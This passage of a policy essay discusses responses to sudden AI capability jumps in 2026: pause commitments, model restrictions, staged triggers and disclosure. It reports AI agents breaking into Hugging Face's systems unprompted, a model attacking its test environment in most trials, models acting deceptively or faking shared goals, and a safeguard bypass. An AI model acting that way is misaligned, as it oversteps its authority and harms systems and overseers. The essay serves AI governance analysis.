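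A company can respond to a jump this way without treating it as proof of faster progress. When a model scores high, the company tests its research skills and uses the result to decide whether to pause. The main difficulty is writing the test tasks, since Davidson requires ones that a dangerous model could not fail.

He wants demanding protections in place before a company continues, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model, monitoring that prevents a misaligned AI from tampering with its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve decisions to speed up. He also proposes a speed limit, under which the company works out how fast it could safely improve its models and promises not to go faster. It could break that promise if it would otherwise fall behind a rival that was demonstrably less careful.

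### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop if a model crossed a capability threshold before adequate safety and security measures were in place, and described as a core commitment that "we will not train or deploy models unless we have implemented" such measures. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model that had passed a threshold only after strengthening its safeguards and assessing the model again.

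Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February. It said it would keep what had worked over more than two years and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The new policy describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the total risk from AI depends on several developers. On that view, if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could continue, and the public might be no safer.

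Other companies reason similarly. As Anterola and colleagues note, Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI considers what other developers are doing when it judges how much risk its own model adds. Davidson's exception for a careless rival addresses the same worry, but pausing remains the default and the exception requires evidence about the rival.

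Critics consider the change a broken promise. In November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Anterola and colleagues warn more broadly that if one company adopts weaker conditions, the others come under pressure to do the same, which makes the collective problem worse.

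Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company in the middle of the field, since its rivals would set the pace whether or not it paused. It is less convincing for Anthropic, which by METR's estimates is speeding up more than the others. A pause there would therefore remove an unusually large part of the recent acceleration, at least until another company caught up. It might also give governments a few months to prepare. The February change kept the threshold for faster progress but removed Anthropic's commitment to stop after crossing it.

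### The dispute over the August report

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that explain whether its models have crossed its thresholds. The February 2026 report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, already had weak evidence on research automation. Opus 4.6 was too good for Anthropic's tests of autonomous work to be informative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

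METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but judged that Anthropic had not shown it. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed partly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research, which is the situation a rate threshold is meant to catch.

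By August, the question was much harder to settle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July and included the updated threshold for research automation. Its public finding was that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this than before.

The private version called a doubling plausible. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

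METR said in its November review that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

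The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only errors in the models' scores, and the baseline could also be wrong. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping by then, the baseline was too fast and the true ratio is higher. Better benchmarks would not settle whether the ratio has reached 2 when the estimate is this close.

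How sure the company has to be matters more. If it waits until its best estimate reaches 2, it responds only when a doubling is about as likely as not. Under the rule for weighing false alarms against missed accelerations, that standard is too strict for extra testing or a report to the government, since a "plausible" doubling would be enough to justify either. The same standard may be too lax for a halt to development.

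The companies have used a lower standard of proof for weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its threshold for biological threats even though it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic applied its own weapons threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. If Anthropic had treated research automation the same way, it would have acted in August as though its progress had doubled. A likely objection is that a precaution against faster research could slow the whole company, while one against weapons advice mostly restricts a few dangerous uses. That is a reason to start with less disruptive measures, but it doesn't weaken the evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expected companies to change or ignore thresholds that their models crossed in ways that seemed harmless.

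Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model keeps the public from misusing it, so it is a suitable response when a model crosses a threshold for weapons or hacking capabilities. It does little to slow research, because the company's staff can still use the model to build the next one.

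## How have companies and governments reacted to sudden advances?

Of the main reactions to sudden AI advances in 2026, only OpenAI's slowdown in August followed a threshold a company had written in advance. Executives and officials largely improvised the others. For each case, it helps to know what people had observed, whether they feared the new model itself or the pace of progress, what they did and what they gave up to do it, and whether later events supported them.

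Two earlier alarms were mostly about the pace of progress. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No leading company stopped, and Epoch AI's best estimate is that progress next sped up about a year later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 and seemed to have cost far less to train. The chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and American politicians called for tighter limits on chip exports. But training costs had been falling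 quickly for years, and Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). No AI company had restricted a new model this way before. Anthropic was responding to the model itself and did not treat the jump as evidence that AI had doubled the company's rate of progress.

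The general public got access after nine weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 publicly on 9 June with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. During the last month of the wait, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

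The delay cost Anthropic sales and kept a useful model from most of its customers. Nobody can know whether the delay prevented any attacks. Anthropic could not have protected the public for long by itself, because OpenAI was already finishing an advanced cybersecurity product when Anthropic made its announcement. OpenAI restricted access in a similar way. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that only vetted security companies and researchers could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

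### The June executive order

On his first day in office, President Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes part of the change to Mythos and other models that could find security flaws unusually fast. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

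On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order's purpose as oversight of cybersecurity risks. The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software flaws.

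Officials were reacting to what existing models could do, but the order also covers models that companies haven't built yet. Early access is therefore useful preparation whether or not progress has sped up, like the extra testing in the earlier worked example. It also seemed to put little burden on companies, because they could decline. Just Security points out that the order doesn't create a licensing system or rely on any existing law that would allow one.

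### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after their release. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

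The administration again cited a present danger, that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the official letter gave no details. It later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

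Anthropic then tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass, and the government could have learned this by running the same comparison before it acted.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four criteria: how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first. Because Anthropic proposed the criteria after the dispute, it could easily have chosen ones that favor it, but the first would matter in any fair assessment.

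The models were unavailable to most users for 19 days. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, then lifted all controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

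This outcome doesn't show how dangerous officials thought the models were. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a longer dispute, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle. The government may have feared the models, wanted leverage over the company, or both.

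### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI objected to making this the usual process, but said cooperating was the best route to a wider release. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills "High", below the "Critical" level at which it would have had to halt development until it had adequate safeguards.

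The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls that system "arbitrary" and objects that the government acted only after release. Both criticisms are fair, because a company can't prepare for a condition that officials announce only after deciding that its model meets it.

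Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration finished a more detailed framework in August but kept it secret. Even the companies that officials briefed were unsure how long reviews would take or who would see their models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government's triggers are based on dangerous abilities, a jump above the earlier trend or something else. They also can't check whether officials apply the triggers consistently.

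### OpenAI slows its own work

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research and paused certain training for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Astra, the company's next major model, was not involved in the incident.

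Astra soon caused separate alarm over its hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking concerns.

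OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that the slowdown had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety research into the more secure systems so that this work could resume first.

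Further tests supported the precaution, and by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills.

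OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the conduct behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The improvement can't be credited entirely to the pause, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects. The figures also come from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

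OpenAI's reasons were mainly about present danger. It mentioned rapid progress in its internal research and wrote that capabilities were "rapidly accelerating", but it published no measurement of the acceleration and didn't invoke its own threshold for faster AI progress. An accident prompted the two-week training pause, which didn't depend on a new model. A company watching only for high scores would have missed the accident.

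### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, notes that Amodei had changed his mind since January, when he argued that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, he cited the Hugging Face incident and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two reasons are connected because faster progress would leave less time to correct such agents' behaviour.

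His plan had three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law might stand in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

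Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training altogether. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to study how AI can go wrong.

In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), Parmy Olson argues that if Amodei believed his own warning, he would stop Anthropic's most advanced research, especially work on AI that can build its successors. She cites a precedent from 1974, when leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments. She adds that Anthropic could remain very valuable by helping businesses use the models it already has.

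Her criticism is strongest on the first step of the plan, because outside evaluators can find out how fast a company is moving but don't slow it down. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies and governments. Amodei would likely answer, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that less careful companies could continue. Biologists in 1974 also had far less money at stake and fewer rivals to persuade.

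Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing AI development, and that the company was about to sell shares. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect the leader's position. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

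Others doubted the case for slowing down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported scepticism about a warning Anthropic gave in June. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* examined an open letter that preceded Amodei's essay and found that its argument depends on three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that automating it is dangerous, and that preparing to slow it down is a good remedy. Someone could accept the first two and still think that a slowdown would do more harm than good.

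Later evidence partly supports Amodei's claim about the pace of progress. METR's November estimates made the word "drastically" more credible for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole. It is too early to judge his warning about rogue agents, which covers March to September 2027.

The political response was quick but not binding. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal obligations. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development,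 but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Dangerous abilities and faster progress

The 2026 cases differ in the kind of evidence people cited and in how long the restrictions lasted.

| Reaction | Evidence cited | Main stated worry | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | One model's hacking skills | Present danger | Nine weeks until a public version |
| Executive order, June | Hacking skills of several models | Present danger | Continuing |
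| Export controls, June | One way around a model's safeguards | Present danger | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | A government request | National security | First stage of release |
| OpenAI's slowdown, summer | An accident and one model's test results | Present danger | Several weeks, with some work held back longer |
| Amodei's call, September | Months of faster progress and the same accident | Pace and future danger | Continuing |

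When companies restricted a single model, they cited what it could already do, and nobody cited how far it was above trend. Anthropic would have had the same reason to restrict Mythos if the model had been on trend. Only Amodei made the pace of progress a central reason for action, and he cited several months of change rather than one release.

The restrictions on single models also took effect much sooner than any limit on the pace of AI development, partly because they had a clear end. Anthropic and OpenAI could build safeguards, test them and release the model. A general slowdown has no clear end unless someone decides in advance how much to slow down.

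Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't independent. Mythos helped bring about the executive order, which was the background to the next two government actions. The Hugging Face incident influenced OpenAI's slowdown and Amodei's essay. All six cases come from one country within about six months, and nearly all involve hacking. The reasons given publicly may also differ from the real ones. Companies have reasons to emphasise danger, since a model that seems too powerful to release is good advertising, and officials may cite national security for political ends.

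The list also leaves out advances that caused no alarm. AI progress sped up in 2024, but there was no comparable response because researchers needed almost two years to confirm the speedup. Hacking skills show up as soon as someone tests a model, which may be why they dominate the list. A jump in AI research skills would be harder to classify, because the tests that revealed it would also give people a reason to expect faster progress.

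## What should one jump trigger, and what should wait for more evidence?

No company or government restricted a model in 2026 for being far above trend, so there is no precedent for responding to a jump as a sign of faster progress. Two short arguments support opposite responses to such a jump.

### The argument for acting at once

The argument for responding to a single jump has three premises:

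1. A faster growth regime could begin.
2. Its first data would look like a single jump.
3. Waiting for confirmation would use up the time that a response needs.

Governments and companies should therefore act on the first jump.

The first premise is hard to dispute. AI progress sped up in 2024, and METR judges that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025. These changes make a lasting speedup plausible, though neither has gone on long enough to prove that its cause will persist.

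The second premise is true only of some accelerations. If a doubled rate of progress begins with a step up, nobody can tell it from a level shift until the next release. But faster progress can also begin without a step. Anthropic's faster progress seems to have begun around October 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 was still on the old trend in February 2026. Anyone waiting for a jump would not have seen one until Mythos in April. A jump is a reason to investigate, but progress may be speeding up even without one.

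Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the response takes. A company can hold back a finished model in a day, so it can often wait for another release before acting. A government that needs ten months to write a safety standard doesn't have time to wait if the models it worries about might arrive in six.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. The harm from responding when progress hasn't sped up must also be small enough to be worth risking. Extra testing probably meets that condition after one jump, but a broad halt to development probably doesn't.

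### The argument for waiting

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. Most jumps have causes other than faster progress.
2. Responding to a false alarm is costly.
3. Confirmation comes within a few releases.

Governments and companies should therefore wait.

The first premise is probably right. In the earlier worked example, 69 percent of jumps came from ordinary causes such as measurement error or a large training run. But a 31 percent chance of faster progress is enough to justify a minor precaution. The second premise applies to a three-month hold on a model, but not to a few weeks of testing.

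The third premise is the weakest. Researchers needed almost two years to confirm the speed-up of 2024. After Mythos, the next two public Claude models made it look as if nothing had changed, and METR needed seven months and access to unreleased models to conclude otherwise. Confirmation comes quickly only if someone is already collecting the right data, and collecting it is itself a response to the jump.

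| Premise | Does it hold? | Does that depend on the response? |
|---|---|---|
| A faster regime could begin | Yes | No |
| Its first data look like one jump | Sometimes | No |
| Waiting uses up the time needed | For slow measures | Yes |
| Most jumps have other causes | Probably | No |
| False alarms are costly | For burdensome measures | Yes |
| Confirmation comes within a few releases | Rarely, from public scores alone | No |

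Cheap measures that take a long time to prepare should therefore start after the first jump, and costly measures that can start quickly should wait. Some measures are both costly and slow, such as an international limit on the size of training runs. Governments can take these in two stages. After the first jump, diplomats could draft the limit and work out how to verify it, and their governments could decide later whether to bring it into force.

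### Would anyone recognise the alarm?

Both arguments assume that people will agree on what they have seen. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that they won't. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time.

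Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He expected no such alarm for advanced AI. After every advance, respectable experts would still be able to say that the danger was decades away, and people who acted early would look silly.

The usual answer is to write triggers in advance, so that when a jump happens, observers only have to agree on whether the score passed the line, not on what the jump means. Public statements can also help build agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge"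 that companies may need ways to coordinate.

Written triggers have only partly solved Yudkowsky's problem so far. Anthropic had a written threshold for a doubled rate of progress, but the company and METR still disagreed about whether its July models had crossed it. A borderline result was worth arguing over because everyone knew that crossing the threshold would be serious.

Most fire alarms in office buildings are false, but people still leave because it takes only ten minutes. Firefighters then look for a fire before breaking down doors. An AI trigger with a similarly modest first response could go off fairly often without losing people's cooperation.

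### A response in two stages

A staged response starts with steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and adds more burdensome ones only if the evidence gets stronger. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A model at least three months ahead of a trend line fixed in advance | A second unusually large gain, or direct evidence that AI is speeding up research |
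| What happens | Independent retesting, a compute check, disclosure of internal data, an earlier next evaluation, drafting of new rules | A hold on new releases, limits on the largest training runs, stronger security |
| When it expires | After six months | After three months, unless new evidence justifies a renewal |
| What ends it early | An ordinary cause explains most of the jump, and the next comparable model makes a normal gain | Two comparable models make normal gains, and evaluators find no sign of faster research |

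Retesting and the compute check help identify the cause of the jump. Internal data, such as the scores of unreleased models, show whether the gains are continuing. Evaluators can also test the company's next model during training instead of waiting for its release.

Companies need to start recording some of this information before any jump, to provide a baseline. In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended measuring how far leading AI developers had automated their research.

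The second trigger requires another large gain, because a one-time jump alone would keep later models above the old trend line. The next model also has to be comparable in size and purpose, so the smaller Claude models that followed Mythos would not have counted.

The alternative trigger is direct evidence of AI research automation, which can reveal accelerations that the scores miss. In the worked example, 40 percent of real accelerations show no second jump in the next release. In those cases, a randomised trial might still show that the new model makes researchers much faster, or company records might show algorithms improving more quickly with no extra staff or chips.

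The staged response also greatly reduces the burden of false alarms. Of the 260 jumps in the earlier example, 180 were false alarms. Holding a model after each false alarm would impose a burden of 1,800 units. Testing after each one imposes 180, and the 27 needless holds that follow a second jump add 270, for a total of 450.

An expiry date keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. It also requires anyone who wants to continue the measure to produce new evidence. But a company could try to withhold its data until the measure expires, so each day the data is late should extend the measure by a day.

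### One jump, with two endings

In the first section's example, a company's quarterly models scored 138, 142 and 146, and the next scored 154 instead of the expected 150. That model is three months ahead of trend, so stage 1 begins. The government also starts work on its ten-month safety standard for models that score 170.

Suppose first that the jump fades. Within a month, outside evaluators confirm the score and learn that the training run was 1.8 times the expected size. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, the larger run accounts for 3.8 of the 4 extra points. The company goes back to its usual schedule, and three months after the jump its next model scores 154, exactly on the old line, so Stage 1 ends.

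The only loss is some of the company's staff time, and the drafting is still useful. On the old trend, a model that scores 170 will arrive 15 months after the jump, so the standard can be ready five months early.

Now suppose that the pace of progress has doubled. Evaluators confirm the score again, but this time the training run was the expected size, so it explains none of the jump. Three months later, the next model scores 162. The probability of a faster regime rises from 31 to 64 percent, and stage 2 begins.

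Six months after the jump, the company finishes a model that scores 170. This third large gain is a good reason to renew stage 2. The standard won't be ready until month 10, so the company must hold the model for four months. If the government had started drafting only after the second jump, the standard wouldn't have been ready until month 13 and the hold would have lasted seven months. Early drafting therefore avoids three months of delay in the case where delay does the most harm.

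The company's own researchers could still use the 170 model during those four months, and a model can be dangerous before its public release (METR, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, January 2025). Stage 2 therefore also includes limits on training runs and stronger security inside the company.

The same rules would have started stage 1 for Mythos in April 2026, since it was four or five months ahead of Anthropic's trend. METR's investigation took about 12 weeks from its staff's arrival to publication. If they had arrived in late April, they could have finished in July instead of November. Their estimate would have been less certain with several months' less data, but the government would have had much better evidence than public scores.

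### Moving the line

A company can rewrite a trigger just as a model reaches it. Anthropic changed its threshold for faster progress in April 2026 and again in July. Both changes may have been improvements, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has corrected a threshold or weakened it.

Some critics argue for *retroactive if-then commitments*, the promises a careful person would have made in 2020, before anyone had got used to today's models. Such a person might have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. The critics say companies should therefore act as though they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections. They would count borderline results too, because precautions are meant for systems that look potentially dangerous.

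Asking what people would have promised in 2020 is a useful check on those who explain away one warning sign at a time. But nobody knows what they would have written then, and a critic who picks the promise today already knows how current models behave and which promises would be broken. Researchers have also learned since 2020 that some behaviour that would have sounded alarming then is manageable, at least in current models. That lesson deserves some suspicion, though, because someone who keeps raising the threshold for alarm could say the same thing at every step.

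Publishing triggers in advance avoids guesswork. To make them harder to change later, a company could apply any revision only to models that begin training afterwards, and report results under both the old and new wording for a year.

Mowshowitz expects companies to find ways around a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He would still like them to honour a threshold when they think the crossing shouldn't count. That is much easier if crossing it leads to a few weeks of tests instead of a halt.

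### Getting the evidence out of companies

Stage 1 depends on data that only the companies have. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025) sets out what information outsiders would need. According to PulseAugur's short summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, the proposal covers training methods and the abilities of unreleased models. METR recognised that disclosure could help competitors and discourage companies from looking for risks they would then have to report. METR therefore suggested that companies could give some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

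METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. In September, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, made a broader case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that plans to have outsiders "verify" companies' safety claims are premature, because most of those claims are too vague to verify. She thinks outside investigators should first produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

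She gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, can't help set standards if they don't know what companies are doing. Publishing the evidence lets other people judge the evaluators, so a company can't easily choose a lenient one.

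Access has improved since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic still won't publish everything, because some details could help attackers and some, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from METR's November review and whether the missing material was important to the findings. Readers can therefore learn whether something important was removed, but they can't check the missing material themselves.

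When capability jumps, the speed of disclosure matters too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous outside assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. If progress became twice as fast and left six months to prepare, quarterly reports would give the public only about two updates, so evaluators should be able to report a second large gain as soon as they confirm it.

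### When rivals don't follow

*Pacing the Frontier* points out that countries, like companies, are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Its signatories include senior people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so people at competing companies share the worry about slowing down alone.

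The objection is weak against stage 1, because a company doesn't lose its lead when outsiders retest its model or see its records in confidence. It could lose its lead during the three-month hold in stage 2, since competitors may be only a few months behind. Stage 2 would work best as a rule for every leading company, with the same measurements and triggers. If only one company adopted it, that company might reasonably shorten the hold when a rival was about to release a similar model, but it should have to show that the rival was close to releasing it.

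### Danger without a jump

Progress can also become dangerous without any jump or change in its rate. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Under the standard rating formula, a grandmaster rated 250 points above a program scores about 81 percent against it. Ten years later, the program has gained 500 points at that steady pace, and the same grandmaster scores about 19 percent.

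AI models could cross a threshold for hacking or weapons advice in the same way. A staged response to jumps therefore can't replace triggers based on what a model can do. In the worked example, the model that scores 170 still arrives even if the jump fades completely, so the government would have to prepare anyway. The jump affects how quickly it should do so.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

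In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that every company could use to track AI progress and eventually limit it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published some of the company's scores, although they would show competitors where OpenAI stood, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

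A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and estimates the probability of each possible next one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that the test uses text the model didn't see in training, and that OpenAI took this text from its internal source code.

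overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the scores. The last column converts them, assuming that OpenAI used the formula above.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

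Perplexity has a clear advantage over benchmarks because models don't reach 100 percent and make the test useless. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in its perplexity scores in 2026. But small differences matter a great deal, since only 0.23 on the logarithmic scale separates the first ChatGPT from a model capable of groundbreaking mathematics.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning and most later training don't improve the score. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed the speed-up of 2024, because reasoning models caused much of it.

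Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

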